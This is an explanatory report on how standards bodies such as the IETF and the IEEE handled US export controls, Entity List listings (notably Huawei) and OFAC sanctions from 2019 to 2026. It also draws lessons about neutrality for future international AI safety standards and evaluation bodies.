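# Neutrality in technical standards bodies under export controls and sanctions, and the lessons for international AI safety bodies

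## Standards bodies, export controls and what neutrality means

A technical standard is a written specification that lets different makers build things that work together, or test things in the same way. Ethernet, for example, is the set of rules for sending data over the cable between a computer and an office network. Engineers also call it IEEE 802.3, after the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), the professional society whose committee maintains it. *Technologies for Web and cloud service interaction* (2014), a survey of internet technologies, gives Ethernet as its example of the IEEE's global networking standards. The standard lets a laptop from one company work with a network switch from another and a cable from a third, even if the three companies have never spoken to each other.

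Firms that compete hard still want a common specification because it makes the market bigger. Buyers stop worrying that a purchase will tie them to one supplier, and chip makers can produce one part in large numbers instead of six parts in small ones. But each firm would like the standard to include its own designs, because that brings patent royalties and a head start on products. Rivals therefore write the standard together in a standards body, an organisation with rules for arguing over what goes into it. *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* (2024) describes the main bodies as mostly "industry-led and consensus-driven" and their standards as mostly voluntary, though a voluntary standard can become binding once policymakers refer to it in regulation.

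### Who the members are

Standards bodies differ in who counts as a participant, and there are four main arrangements.

Some standards bodies are made up of individuals. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the protocols that carry internet traffic, has no corporate seats. *In-Person and Remote Participation Review at IETF* (2018) describes the IETF as open to anyone interested and its participants as volunteers, from equipment makers to teachers and students. At least formally, an engineer from a large company takes part as an individual.

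Other standards bodies consist of companies and other organisations that join and pay a fee. The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which writes the standards for web pages, works this way, and so do most industry consortia.

*Extraction Of Technical Information From Normative Documents Using Automated Methods* (2018) describes the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) as a worldwide federation of national standards bodies. Its sister organisation for electrical matters, the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), has a similar structure. A Chinese or American company takes part in ISO through its country's delegation rather than as a member, and the delegations have equal votes. ISO and the IEC share a subcommittee on artificial intelligence.

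Finally, some standards bodies are made up of states. The main one in this field is the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), a United Nations agency. Companies can contribute to its technical work, but only governments are full members.

Government pressure affects a standards body differently depending on whether its participants are individuals, companies or national delegations. A chair can ask an individual to leave the room, and a consortium can cancel a company's membership. A national delegation is much harder to remove, and it keeps its vote even if a foreign government blacklists one of the firms behind it.

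### What US export controls cover

An export control is a law that requires a government licence to transfer certain goods, software or knowledge to foreigners. American controls matter most to standards bodies because American companies and engineers take part in nearly all the large ones. The main American controls are the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) administers under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018.

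BIS's *Part 730*, the general introduction to the EAR, explains that the regulations cover purely civilian items as well as "dual-use" ones, which have both civil and military applications. But only a small share of exports needs a licence application, depending on the item, its destination, its recipient and its intended use. The rules also apply when a foreign company re-exports American goods, and to some foreign-made products that contain enough controlled American content or are the direct product of certain American technology.

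The EAR affects standards work because it controls information as well as machines. A 2019 blog post, *Export Restrictions, Membership Organizations and Huawei*, explains that information needed to develop, produce or use a controlled item counts as "technology", so an engineer who describes an unpublished design to a foreign colleague may be making an export. Information that is already public falls outside the EAR. In 2019 this left open-source programmers, who mostly work in public, at little risk, but most standards bodies limited their drafts and meetings to members and so risked violating the rules. BIS's *Standards-Related Activities and the Export Administration Regulations* has since changed the rules for standards work so that controls do not impede American participation.

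An explanation can also count as an export without crossing a border. Releasing controlled knowledge to a foreign national inside the United States is a "deemed export", which the law treats as an export to that person's country. According to BIS's *Deemed Exports*, the rule does not cover US citizens, permanent residents or people with certain protected status. For someone with more than one foreign nationality or residence, BIS generally goes by whichever the person acquired last, according to its *Deemed exports*. If an American engineer at a meeting in San Diego sketches a controlled, unpublished circuit on a whiteboard in front of a visiting Chinese engineer, the law treats the sketch as an export to China. Moving the meeting to Paris would not help much, because BIS applies a parallel rule, the deemed re-export, to controlled American technology released to a third-country national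 overseas.

### The Entity List

Most of the EAR deal with items and destinations, but the Entity List restricts exports to named recipients. BIS started the list in February 1997 to warn exporters about organisations that might divert goods to weapons of mass destruction, and has since widened the grounds for listing considerably. According to BIS's *Entity List FAQs* (2016), BIS can now list a foreign organisation for activities contrary to US national security or foreign policy, even if it never broke an export rule. A committee from the Departments of Commerce, State, Defense and Energy, joined by the Treasury where appropriate, generally decides which organisations to add or remove. Exporters need a licence to send a listed organisation the items specified in its entry, which for many entries means everything under the EAR, and the most common policy is to presume that applications will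 be refused. Export controls became a problem for standards meetings when BIS added Huawei, the Chinese telecoms company, to the list in May 2019.

The list restricts what goes *to* a listed organisation and leaves most other dealings alone. American companies may buy from a listed firm, and banks may wire it money, as long as the transaction is not connected to an unlawful export. In guidance from May 2019, the IEEE concluded that it could accept sponsorship money from a listed company and pay hotel bills for the company's employees, but could not give one of them a small gift made in the United States. A listed participant is therefore a problem for a standards body mainly because of what it might hear, and hardly at all because of its membership fee or contributions.

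A listing does not automatically extend to a legally separate company in the same group. In September 2025 BIS issued a rule to extend listings to affiliates, broadly companies at least half owned by listed organisations. BIS suspended the rule that November, and its *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) keeps the rule suspended until 10 January 2027. If the rule returns, some standards participants will immediately become restricted without being listed themselves. The IEEE's guidance already restricts employees of a listed company's unlisted subsidiary in groups where companies hold the membership, because the listed parent could take over the membership and direct the vote. It does not restrict them in groups where people take part as individuals.

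### Why sanctions are a different instrument

Sanctions are bans on dealings with named persons or countries. In the United States, the Treasury's Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC) runs them. Its main list, the Specially Designated Nationals and Blocked Persons List (SDN List), holds thousands of names. OFAC's *Introduction to the Office of Foreign Assets Control* (2026) explains that Americans generally may not transact with anyone on the list and must freeze any property of listed persons in their possession. The same ban covers companies at least half owned by listed persons, even if the companies are not listed themselves. OFAC also bars most dealings with whole territories, currently Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Crimea and the Russian-backed "people's republics" of Donetsk and Luhansk.

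Export controls, including those on deemed exports, aim to keep a capability out of someone's hands. Sanctions aim to change someone's behaviour by cutting them off, above all from the American financial system. Export controls therefore restrict what is handed over, while sanctions restrict dealings with particular parties. For example, an American standards body can keep membership dues paid by a company on the Entity List, but if a person on the SDN List pays, the body must freeze the money in a separate, interest-bearing account in the United States and report it to OFAC within ten business days.

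Publishing everything also helps much less with sanctions than with export controls. Public information is outside the EAR, so a body can deal with much of its Entity List problem by working in the open. Some sanctions programmes exempt "information or informational materials", but the exemptions differ, and they do not obviously cover a committee seat or a service that the body performs for a member. A body may face both regimes at once, since one company can be on both the Entity List and a sanctions list.

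US sanctions can still affect a standards body based abroad. US citizens and permanent residents must obey OFAC's rules wherever they live, so an American who chairs a committee in Geneva is still bound by them. People who are not American can be penalized for causing an American to break the rules, and under "secondary" sanctions OFAC can punish foreigners for their own dealings with a blocked person.

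### When a technology becomes strategic

A technology becomes strategically controlled when a government decides that a rival's access to it is a security problem and starts requiring permission to trade in it. The government can list the item, the recipient or the use. It often starts with one and adds the others as people find ways around the controls.

Advanced AI chips are the clearest current case. The United States already restricted shipments of these chips to China, but Chinese companies could still rent time on them in data centres elsewhere. In November 2026 BIS (2026) issued a rule to close that gap. According to a client note from the law firm Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the rule requires a licence for advanced chips for data centres that provide "significant" computing power to companies headquartered in China or in other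 countries under a US arms embargo. It also requires licences for shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, but excludes qualifying buyers with American headquarters.

China does the same to the United States. A 2024 measure bars, in principle, exports to the United States of dual-use items related to gallium, germanium and antimony, materials that chip and electronics makers need. Beijing has suspended it until 27 January 2027, according to *China continues suspending part of control measures on dual-use items export* (2026). China also put 16 US entities on its export control list in April 2025. Xinhua's *China extends suspension of export controls on 16 U.S. entities* (2026) reports that it has suspended those measures for another two months as part of its trade talks with Washington. Standards commonly take years to write, but a committee whose subject has become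 strategic has to plan that work around restrictions that two governments are renewing or waiving a couple of months at a time.

### Four things people mean by neutral

In 2000, the World Trade Organization (WTO) committee on technical barriers to trade agreed six principles that are the nearest thing to an official definition of a fair standards process. SAC/TC 265, a Chinese standards committee, reprints them in *世界贸易组织(WTO)对标准化有哪些要求?* ("What does the WTO require of standardisation?"). Among other things, membership should be open without discrimination, the process should not favour particular suppliers, countries or regions, and international bodies should avoid writing conflicting standards. None of the six deals with a government that constrains a standards body through its own domestic law, as happens under export controls. This section therefore splits neutrality into four kinds.

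Open access means that anyone may take part and anyone may use the result. The IETF nearly meets both conditions. It charges no royalties for its standards, but in 2018 registration for a single meeting cost around $700, plus flights and hotels.

Equal say means that the same rules on seats, votes and leadership apply to every participant, so a rule that kept one member out of the chair would breach it. Influence can still be very uneven under equal rules. *Who shapes Web standards?* (2025) counted the people each organisation sends to W3C groups and measured their concentration with a Gini index, where 0 means that every organisation sends the same number and 1 means that a single organisation sends everybody. The index was 0.68 in the groups for paying members and 0.44 in the groups open to all, and apart from the W3C's own invited experts, the four largest contingents came from major browser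 makers. This concentration may be a good reason to worry about the W3C, but it does not breach equal say.

Independent decision means that no government can dictate what the body decides or whom it admits. Complete independence is impossible because every organisation has to obey some country's law. A body's independence therefore depends on whether a government can settle questions that the members would otherwise have settled themselves. The legal seat, the country under whose law the body is incorporated, matters a lot here. The IEEE, for example, justified its 2019 restrictions by pointing out that it is a New York corporation.

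Neutrality can also mean one shared standard, where rival blocs keep using the same specification. Unlike the other kinds of neutrality, this depends on what happens outside the standards body's meetings, in factories and procurement offices.

An invented case shows how a body can lose some of these and keep others. Sixty companies run a body, incorporated in Delaware, that writes the standard for the radio link in hospital monitors. One of them, Tarn, has its headquarters in a country on bad terms with the United States, and BIS puts it on the Entity List. On legal advice, the body publishes every draft and opens every technical meeting to the public. Tarn's engineers keep coming, and open access is now wider. But the steering committee, which picks the chairs and settles disputes, still meets in private, and its conversations sometimes turn technical. The lawyers do not want Tarn in the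 room, so Tarn loses its seat and no longer has an equal say. Independent decision has suffered as well. Nobody in Washington ordered Tarn off the committee, but the other members would have kept it there if US law had let them do so safely. Hospitals in both countries still buy monitors built to the same specification. A year later, Tarn's government, angry about the seat, orders its hospitals to buy only monitors that follow a new national standard, so the two countries no longer share one standard. Open access remains, and anyone in Tarn's country can still download the old document.

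### Why AI safety bodies raise the question

Since 2019, real standards bodies have faced versions of Tarn's problem and responded in different ways. Some opened up their proceedings, some restricted the listed members, and one moved its legal seat to another country. The question is which of these responses would work for a body with members from rival blocs that writes AI safety standards or tests AI models. This matters now because several of the proposed international AI bodies would need both American and Chinese participation to be of much use, and because AI is already strategic at every level, starting with chips.

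There is also reason to doubt that the answers will carry over to AI safety bodies. The easiest defence against the EAR is to publish, which suits documents that would be published anyway. It suits AI evaluations much less well. Evaluations test what a model can do or how it behaves, and the ones that matter most for safety look for dangerous abilities, such as help with building a biological weapon. Publishing their methods and results may be irresponsible. The tester may also need privileged access to the model, perhaps even to its weights, the numbers that make up the trained model and let whoever holds them run it. Standards and evaluations may also need different kinds of neutrality. A safety standard does most of its good if both blocs use it, whoever took part in writing it. A test result is useful to a rival only if the rival believes it, and independent decision-making probably matters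 more for that than open access does.

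## How US export law came to exempt standards work

Publishing protects a standards body from the EAR only as far as BIS's rules allow. Between May 2019 and July 2024, BIS changed its position on standards work five times, usually because the previous position left US companies unsure what their engineers could say in front of a company on the Entity List.

The publication exemption in section 734.7 of the EAR applied throughout, but it covers only unclassified technology and software that are available to the public and that anyone may pass on. The trouble was over the drafts, slides, test results and committee arguments that come before publication.

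### Huawei's listing and the 5G clause

BIS's *Addition of Entities to the Entity List* (2019) put Huawei and 68 of its non-US affiliates on the list from 16 May 2019, for reasons unrelated to standards. The committee that decides on listings cited a 13-count federal indictment in New York that accused Huawei of supplying goods, technology and banking services from the United States to Iran without OFAC's permission. It added the affiliates because it expected Huawei to use them to get around its own listing.

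From that day, anyone sending Huawei anything subject to the EAR, even the least sensitive items, needed a licence, with the usual presumption of refusal. The Commerce Control List sets out the items that BIS controls by type and the reasons for controlling each one. Items that are subject to the EAR but not on the list are called EAR99. Items that BIS controls only for anti-terrorism reasons are slightly more sensitive. Neither group normally needs a licence to go to a Chinese company, but both now needed one to go to Huawei. Huawei sat in many of the same standards bodies as US companies, and its listing included no exception for work in them.

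Four days later, BIS's *Temporary General License* (2019) restored the old rules for 90 days, but only for four activities. Three concerned existing networks, existing handsets and the reporting of security flaws. The fourth was engagement with Huawei "as necessary for the development of 5G standards" in a "duly recognized" international body. BIS named eight examples of such bodies, including the IEEE, the IETF, the ITU and 3GPP, the partnership that writes the specifications for mobile networks. Before relying on the licence, an exporter had to certify in writing that the release qualified and keep the statement on file.

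The clause covered only work necessary for 5G, so an engineer working with the same Huawei colleagues on unrelated Wi-Fi or video compression was not protected. It also restored only what had been lawful before the listing, so technology that had needed a licence for China in April still needed one in June.

### August 2019: the clause goes

BIS extended the temporary licence in August 2019 but removed the 5G clause. It explained in the Federal Register (2019) that existing EAR provisions were enough to deal with standards bodies. The American National Standards Institute (ANSI, 2019) found this generally consistent with its June letter to BIS, in which it had relied on the publication exemption to defend talks with Huawei.

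On the same day, however, BIS posted its *General Advisory Opinion Concerning Prohibited Activities*, which interpreted the exemption narrowly. If a listed company was involved, US participants needed a licence to disclose unpublished technology in a closed working group, a closed committee call, a members-only document archive or a private presentation. This applied whether the organisation called itself an international standards body or a consortium. The opinion covered every listed company, not just Huawei.

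Only one of BIS's examples depended on whether the parties intended to publish. Exchanging position papers and drafts was on the list if they did not intend the contents to become public, for instance in a final standards report. A paper written for the published standard could therefore circulate, at least on a natural reading, but an engineer who explained it in a closed meeting was at risk. The IETF, which anyone may join, was much better placed under this opinion than a consortium with a members-only archive.

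### June 2020: an exemption for Huawei alone

BIS's *Release of “Technology” to Certain Entities on the Entity List* (2020) withdrew the opinion after ten months, on 18 June 2020, and put an exception into the Entity List entries for Huawei and its affiliates, which by then numbered 114. US participants could release technology to Huawei without a licence if it was EAR99 or under anti-terrorism controls only, and if the release was to help develop or revise a "standard" in a "standards organization". The Department of Commerce presented this as restoring, for standards work only, what companies could tell Huawei without a licence before the listing.

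Both definitions came from a government circular on how federal agencies should use private standards, and they suited the exception poorly. For example, under the circular, a standards organisation should have an appeals process, so consortia without one could not be sure they qualified. Companies also asked whether the exception covered testing products against a finished standard.

BIS's *Authorization of Certain “Items” to Entities on the Entity List* (2022) summarises the 22 public comments on the 2020 rule. All of them supported the rule in general, but most said it had not solved the problem. The largest gap was that the exception covered only Huawei. A US company could discuss a proposal with Huawei but not with a smaller listed company, and it might not know that the smaller company was present, because bodies made up of national delegations require participants to declare a country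 but not an employer. Commenters also pointed out that the exception covered technology but not software, although standards groups regularly exchange code, for instance to show how a proposed video format would perform. The exception also left out encryption, which any secure mobile network standard needs.

BIS (2024) later reported that US companies had stopped sharing information in international bodies because companies other than Huawei on the Entity List were taking part, and that standards bodies had begun to see the United States as a poor place to hold meetings.

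### September 2022: the activity, not the organisation

In 2022 BIS stopped trying to define a standards organisation and instead defined a "standards-related activity", so a consortium's legal form no longer mattered. The new exemption took effect on 9 September. It added software with the same low classifications and certain technology and software for cryptographic functions, meaning the ordinary encryption and decryption that phones and printers do, but still excluded tools for breaking encryption. The exemption applied only if the resulting standard was intended for publication.

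The 2022 rule lifted only the licence requirement that comes from section 744.11, the general ground for listing, although BIS announced that the exemption now applied to every company on the Entity List. BIS counted more than 400 additions to the list since June 2020 whose licence requirement cited some other provision. The rule also didn't change the separate restrictions on military end users or the restrictions on Russia and Belarus, which extend to some EAR99 items. Companies therefore still had to check who was attending a meeting and on what legal ground BIS had restricted them. One commenter expected its lawyers to keep it out of any meeting that a listed company might attend.

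The definition covered only standards "with which compliance is not mandatory", which caused a problem for voluntary standards that later became law, as some in aviation have. It also left companies unsure whether the exemption continued after publication, when most testing takes place.

### July 2024: outside the regulations altogether

In its interim rule of 18 July 2024, BIS moved the exemption from the Entity List provisions to Part 734 of the EAR, which defines what the regulations cover. Under the 2020 and 2022 rules, BIS had waived the licence requirement, but the technology remained subject to the EAR and exporters still had to keep records. Since July 2024 a qualifying release has been outside the EAR, whether the recipient is Huawei, a military end user or a Russian aviation regulator.

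The definition, in section 734.10(b), has four parts.

- **The standard.** A standard is any document for common and repeated use that sets rules, guidelines or characteristics for products or for the ways of making them. Procedures for checking whether a product conforms count as well. BIS dropped the words about compliance not being mandatory.
- **The activity.** The work may be developing, adopting or applying a standard. BIS spells this out to include revising, interpreting, implementing and maintaining one, so the exemption continues after publication.
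- **The information.** It must be technology or software that is EAR99, under anti-terrorism controls only, or in the cryptographic group that BIS added in 2022.
- **Publication.** The work must be for a standard that is already published, or the participants must intend to publish the standard that results.

The publication exemption in section 734.7 requires the information itself to be public, while the standards exemption in section 734.10 requires only the *standard* to be public or on its way to publication. An engineer's slides therefore stay exempt even if they never leave a members-only archive and the committee rejects her idea. The exemption depends on whether the participants intend to publish the finished standard. BIS set no test for that intention, though a body with a written policy of publishing its standards would presumably have little trouble proving it.

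A standard can also count as "published" if it is sold or reserved for members, as long as any interested member of the public could pay the dues and join. A standard would not qualify if the body admitted members by invitation and kept the final text to itself. An AI safety body would therefore have a good claim to the exemption for a standard it meant to publish, but a much weaker one for a confidential test method. The controls on AI models themselves are a separate matter.

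### One engineer, seven dates

Suppose an engineer from a US company speaks at a closed 5G working group in a recognised standards body that will publish the result. Two Huawei delegates are in the room. The engineer has two unpublished proposals, a radio technique that counts as EAR99 and an encryption technique of the kind that BIS added to the exemption in 2022.

| Date of the meeting | Licence for the radio proposal? | Licence for the encryption proposal? |
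|---|---|---|
| 15 May 2019 | No | Depends on the ordinary encryption rules for China |
| 16 to 19 May 2019 | Yes | Yes |
| 20 May to 18 August 2019 | No, but a written certification | Same answer as on 15 May, plus the certification |
| 19 August 2019 to 17 June 2020 | Yes | Yes |
| 18 June 2020 to 8 September 2022 | No | Yes |
| 9 September 2022 to 17 July 2024 | No | No |
| From 18 July 2024 | No, outside the EAR | No, outside the EAR |

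The answer for the radio proposal changed four times in thirteen months, while the proposal and the audience stayed the same.

Small changes to the scene would alter the table. If the group had been working on Wi-Fi, she would have needed a licence in June 2019 too. If she had brought simulation software instead of slides, she would have needed one in 2021. If a different listed company had been in the room, she would have needed a licence until September 2022, or until July 2024 if BIS had listed that company on one of the other grounds. In the winter of 2019, she could have avoided the problem by presenting in public, where anyone could hear her and repeat what she said.

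### Why BIS thought silence was the greater risk

BIS argued, more firmly with each rule, that US national security suffers when American engineers stay silent. It did not present the exemptions as a concession to China. By 2024 it held that the threat from losing US participation "far outweighs" the risk of releasing low-level technology to listed companies.

There were several arguments for the exemption. Standards get written whether or not American companies take part, and those that stay out must later build to rules their rivals wrote. If the common body becomes unworkable, China has more reason to write its own standards, and its market is large enough to make others follow them. Standards bodies usually ask participants to license any patents the standard needs on reasonable and non-discriminatory terms. Commenters told BIS that a company shut out of the process, having made no such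 promise, could use its patents against others. Exclusion could also harm security, since listed companies find flaws in widely used products and may not disclose those flaws if nobody will meet with them.

BIS states this more confidently than its evidence supports. It gives no count of meetings that US companies missed or proposals that they withheld. It relied on comments, and 18 of the 22 comments on the 2020 rule came from associations and industry organisations, several of them standards bodies with an obvious interest in a wider exemption. But these groups were also best placed to know about the problem, and it is hard to see why they would have invented it. A company lawyer who cannot tell who will be at a meeting has good reason to advise against taking part.

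None of the comments BIS summarised on the 2020 rule opposed the exemption, so the case against it has to come mostly from BIS's own earlier positions. BIS listed Huawei for its alleged conduct, including deceiving US authorities, and applied the licence requirement to every item for that reason. By this logic, it doesn't matter how sensitive a particular radio technique is. Engineers in a working group also explain why a design failed and what they tried next, and a rival can learn a lot from that without receiving a blueprint.

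The definition of a standards-related activity is also broad. It includes "implementing" a published standard, and a US company could argue that this covers helping a listed firm build a compliant product. The company itself decides whether the exemption applies. Since 2024 it has not had to keep the records that the EAR previously required, so BIS has little way of finding out what the company shared.

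The limit on the type of information addresses most of the worry about Huawei's conduct, because the exemption mostly covers technology that any unlisted Chinese company could receive without a licence. Keeping it from Huawei would achieve little. The objections about breadth and record-keeping are stronger, and BIS could have met them by requiring a short record of each closed session. It chose the simpler rule because companies had told it repeatedly that complicated rules kept them out of standards meetings.

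### What the exemption leaves out

The exemption covers technology and software but not goods, such as a prototype shipped to Huawei's laboratory. At confidential events called plugfests, vendors often test whether their unreleased products work together. The technical information they exchange there to make a published standard work can qualify for the exemption.

More sensitive information remains subject to export controls even in a standards meeting. If the engineer explained an unpublished chip-making process that BIS controls for national security reasons, publishing the standard would not exempt her disclosure.

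Whether the exemption covers a private exchange depends more on its subject than its setting. BIS explained in 2022 that one-on-one discussions unrelated to standards work still needed a licence if they released controlled technology. Two engineers settling a clause of the draft in a corridor are probably still doing standards work, but they are no longer doing it once they move on to how one company's factory cuts its costs.

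The exemption does not cover sanctions, because BIS cannot waive OFAC's rules. One commenter argued that OFAC had not applied its restrictions to standards development, since the work was public and meant for publication. BIS replied only that OFAC's rules were beyond the scope of its own. A body with a member on the SDN List therefore needs an answer from OFAC, even if the EAR allow the work.

BIS can also withdraw the exemption without first giving notice or hearing comments, because the Export Control Reform Act frees it from that usual duty. It removed the 5G clause this way after three months. This limits how much the 2024 rule helps neutrality. The rule does a lot for open access, since listed companies and Americans can sit in the same closed meeting again, but they need one government's permission to do so, and standards bodies are hardly more able to decide independently than they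 were in 2019. One commenter on the 2020 rule had warned that imposing such conditions unilaterally on global bodies invites other countries to retaliate in kind.

### Where the rules stand in December 2026

The 2024 rule is an interim final rule, so it has had full legal force since publication while BIS considers comments and possible changes. The comment period closed on 16 September 2024, and BIS does not appear to have issued a final version. The provision was still in the regulations in June 2025, the date of the text in BIS's *Patents and standards-related activity*. BIS's November 2026 rule on AI chips, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), also amended Part 734, but its summary does not mention standards work.

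The rule on affiliates of listed companies is less settled. BIS has suspended it until 10 January 2027, and DIGITIMES's *US-China trade truce gains breathing room* (2026) links the latest extension to the trade truce between the US and China. According to Xinhua, China's suspension of its controls on the 16 US entities runs from 10 November, so both governments have to decide again at about the same time.

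The return of the affiliates rule would matter less for standards work now than it would have a few years ago. Under the 2020 exemption, Americans would have left a working group if an unlisted subsidiary in it became restricted, unless the subsidiary's parent was Huawei. Since 2024 the exemption has not depended on who receives the information, so the subsidiary's engineers could stay in the group. The company would still face restrictions on everything outside the exemption, such as prototypes, sensitive technology and ordinary business with American suppliers. It might get little warning, because BIS issued the latest extension without asking for comments and has put off considering comments on the original rule until a later rulemaking.

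## How the IETF, the IEEE and private consortia treated listed participants

Within two weeks of Huawei's listing, standards bodies working under the same US rules had reacted very differently. The IETF changed nothing. The IEEE stopped Huawei's employees from reviewing journal papers but let them keep voting on standards. Several industry consortia restricted Huawei's membership, and one removed the company's name from its website. The 2019 blog post *Export Restrictions, Membership Organizations and Huawei* had predicted that responses would differ, depending mainly on how transparent each body was.

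### The IETF and its company

The IETF has no members and decides without formal votes. Anyone can join a working group by subscribing to its public mailing list, and anyone can submit an Internet-Draft, a proposal that goes online for everybody to read. Finished standards appear in a series called Requests for Comments (RFCs) and are free to download. A working group decides by "rough consensus", which means its chairs judge whether the group broadly supports a text and has dealt with the objections to it. In principle, a company cannot win an argument by sending more engineers. Decisions from a meeting go back to the mailing list for confirmation, so people who did not attend can still object.

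A listed participant loses little under this arrangement. Huawei had no seat or vote at the IETF to lose, and anything an American engineer told Huawei's staff on a mailing list was also in an archive that anyone could read.

A US company, the IETF Administration LLC, handles the IETF's money, staff and contracts, because volunteers on a mailing list cannot easily do things like rent a conference hotel. The Internet Society, a nonprofit with offices in Virginia, owns the LLC and receives a yearly report from it on compliance with the law, including sanctions and export controls. According to IETF LLC's *Administrative policies and procedures*, the company's governance policies bind its directors, employees and contractors, but not working group chairs or ordinary participants. US law therefore affects the IETF mostly through the people who run its meetings, although American participants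 must also obey it.

IETF LLC announced its position on Huawei in *Compliance with Recent U.S. Export Regulations* (30 May 2019). It accepted that it had to follow US law but relied on the publication exemption, which also covers material submitted to a process intended to lead to open publication. Because the IETF works in public and makes its standards freely available, the LLC concluded that the Export Administration Regulations (EAR) were "largely inapplicable" and that it did not need to change its practices.

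The LLC noted that BIS's temporary licence named the IETF's 5G work, but its argument relied on the work being public, not on the licence. BIS's removal of the 5G clause that August therefore did not weaken the argument.

The LLC also promised to deal with any "corner cases", without giving examples, and told worried contributors to consult their own lawyers. Such cases might include two engineers settling a disagreement over lunch, or a few authors rewriting a draft on a private call. The public archive does not protect those conversations, and the engineers and their employers bore the legal risk.

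At the IETF, all four kinds of neutrality survived Huawei's listing. Independent decision was the least secure, because the LLC relied on an exemption that BIS writes and could narrow. But the IETF did not need the US government's permission to continue as before.

### Sanctions at the registration desk

Working in public protects the IETF less from sanctions than from export controls, because sanctions restrict dealings with people. IETF LLC's *OFAC Compliance Policy* (2022) therefore covers everyone with whom the company proposes to enter a contract or transaction. Posting to a mailing list is neither, so an engineer in Tehran can discuss a protocol there for years without anyone checking her name against a sanctions list.

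The IETF's policy applies once a participant registers for a meeting. The automated system accepts the registration as usual. At regular intervals, and at least 30 days before the meeting, staff check the names and countries of all registrants and the banks behind their payments. The IETF's executive director is alerted if these checks find a connection to Belarus, Crimea, Cuba, Iran, Myanmar, North Korea, Russia or Syria, or a match or near match between a registrant's name and OFAC's lists. The executive director then decides with the IETF's lawyers what to do, which may include revoking the registration.

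The process is stricter for sponsors, suppliers and other contract partners. Staff check them before the company signs anything, and if there is a match or near match, the company cannot go ahead without the executive director's explicit permission.

The country list is wider than US law requires. It includes Belarus, Myanmar, Russia and Syria, although OFAC does not currently bar most dealings with them. It omits Donetsk and Luhansk, where OFAC does bar most dealings. An alert only starts a review, so including the extra countries may do no harm, but a participant from Minsk faces a review that a participant from Paris does not.

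Fernando Gont, who was studying diversity in the IETF, asked on a public mailing list whether an earlier version of the policy could stop people from Cuba, Iran, Myanmar, North Korea, Sudan or Syria from registering (Gont, 2021, *IETF LLC & IETF Participation from USA-sanctioned countries*). He called that outcome "inappropriate, discriminatory, oppressive, and ultimately unacceptable" and hoped it was not even possible.

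IETF LLC (2021) replied three weeks later, arguing that OFAC's rules concern transactions and trade, while most of what happens at the IETF is speech, which the rules themselves or the US Constitution protect. It knew of no case in which the rules had kept an individual out. If one arose, it said, it could avoid the problematic transaction while still communicating with the person, apply to OFAC for a licence, or fight the matter on legal grounds. It also recommended that groups working on diversity leave OFAC out of their discussions, because the subject was unlikely to affect participation and lawyers were better placed to comment on it.

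The argument from speech is convincing for the mailing lists but weaker for meetings, where a participant pays a US company for a service. The lack of known cases is weak evidence, because someone who read the policy, expected a refusal and never registered would not have appeared in the company's records. The LLC never told Gont that revocation was impossible, and the 2022 version of the policy still allows it.

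Daley (2022), in *Report on IETF Administration LLC Compliance Program*, told the Internet Society that the company had "actively invoked" the policy in 2021, and IETF LLC's 2023 report of the same title repeated this for 2022. Neither report names the people or companies involved or gives the outcome, and both say that nobody had raised a compliance issue with the board or management. The policy may have been applied to a supplier, or to a participant whose name resembled a listed person's, so it is unclear whether any engineer has lost a place because of it.

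The newest public version of the LLC's OFAC policy appears to be dated 26 September 2022, and the LLC still lists an OFAC policy among its operational documents. The policy most visibly affects anonymity. According to *Update on IETF 125 meeting network* (Wood, 2026), the IETF requires real names from everyone who registers, and refuses registrations it believes use false names, to comply with US sanctions.

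Wood was writing about the March 2026 meeting in Shenzhen, where Chinese law also required users of unfiltered internet access to be identified. The IETF insists on such access at its meetings. It was able to hand out anonymous logins at a Beijing meeting in 2010 and had approval to do so again when it booked Shenzhen, but the rules then changed. It had to give China Mobile and China Unicom a list of participants' names and usernames, which the operators were to keep for six months and then destroy. Participants who objected could switch to remote participation and be refunded the difference in price, or cancel without charge.

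### Borders and visas

Participants must also be able to enter the host country. In early 2025 several participants asked the IETF LLC to move the November 2026 meeting out of San Francisco because of changes at the US border. Daley (2025) invited views from the community, and in May the board confirmed San Francisco as the venue.

IETF LLC's *IETF 127 San Francisco reassessment* gives the board's reasons for keeping the meeting in San Francisco. The IETF's venue rules call for a reassessment after a "major event", and the board did not think that the reported detentions and refusals, which were few relative to all travellers, amounted to one. It had heard from as many people who wanted to keep the meeting in San Francisco as wanted to move it. The rules also forbid choosing a venue to endorse or condemn a country's policies. They allow for some countries being hard to enter, and aim only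 to keep the burden from always falling on the same people. The board pointed out that participants from Africa and Asia already regularly reported difficult visa processes and bad treatment at borders.

Moving the meeting would have caused trouble for other people, some of whom told the board that they feared problems getting back into the United States after a meeting abroad. The IETF's *Final response to meeting venue consultations* acknowledges that no venue suits everyone, because many countries refuse entry to citizens of some other country or in practice do not give them visas, and some employers forbid travel to particular places. Before Shenzhen, the LLC asked the IETF's senior technical managers whether enough core participants could attend to make the meeting worth holding, given companies' travel policies and rules about taking devices to China.

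IETF attendance differs a lot between venues. IETF (2026) counted 801 people on site in Shenzhen and 734 online. IETF (2026) counted 1,224 and 555 in Vienna that July. At the last San Francisco meeting before the border dispute, in July 2023, IETF (2023) counted 890 and 544. Nearly half of the participants in Shenzhen were remote, against less than a third in Vienna. Visas are only one possible reason, along with distance, cost and employers' rules. But because of remote access and the mailing lists, a border refusal harms an IETF participant less than it would harm a delegate to a body that makes its decisions in person. Open access is therefore more limited for some people, who can still contribute to the work but miss the conversations in the corridors.

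### The IEEE: one organisation, two answers

The IEEE writes standards, publishes journals and runs conferences, and in May 2019 it treated these activities differently. Its standards arm, the IEEE Standards Association, acted first. On 19 May, its *Statement on Participation of BIS Entity List Entity or Individual* confirmed that a listed company could attend public sessions of standards meetings, submit and present proposals, comment on drafts, and keep its membership and voting rights. Other participants could discuss the company's proposals with it and vote on them. The association relied on the EAR's exemption for information given out at gatherings open to the interested public. Anyone who paid the fee could attend its meetings, and it intended to publish the drafts.

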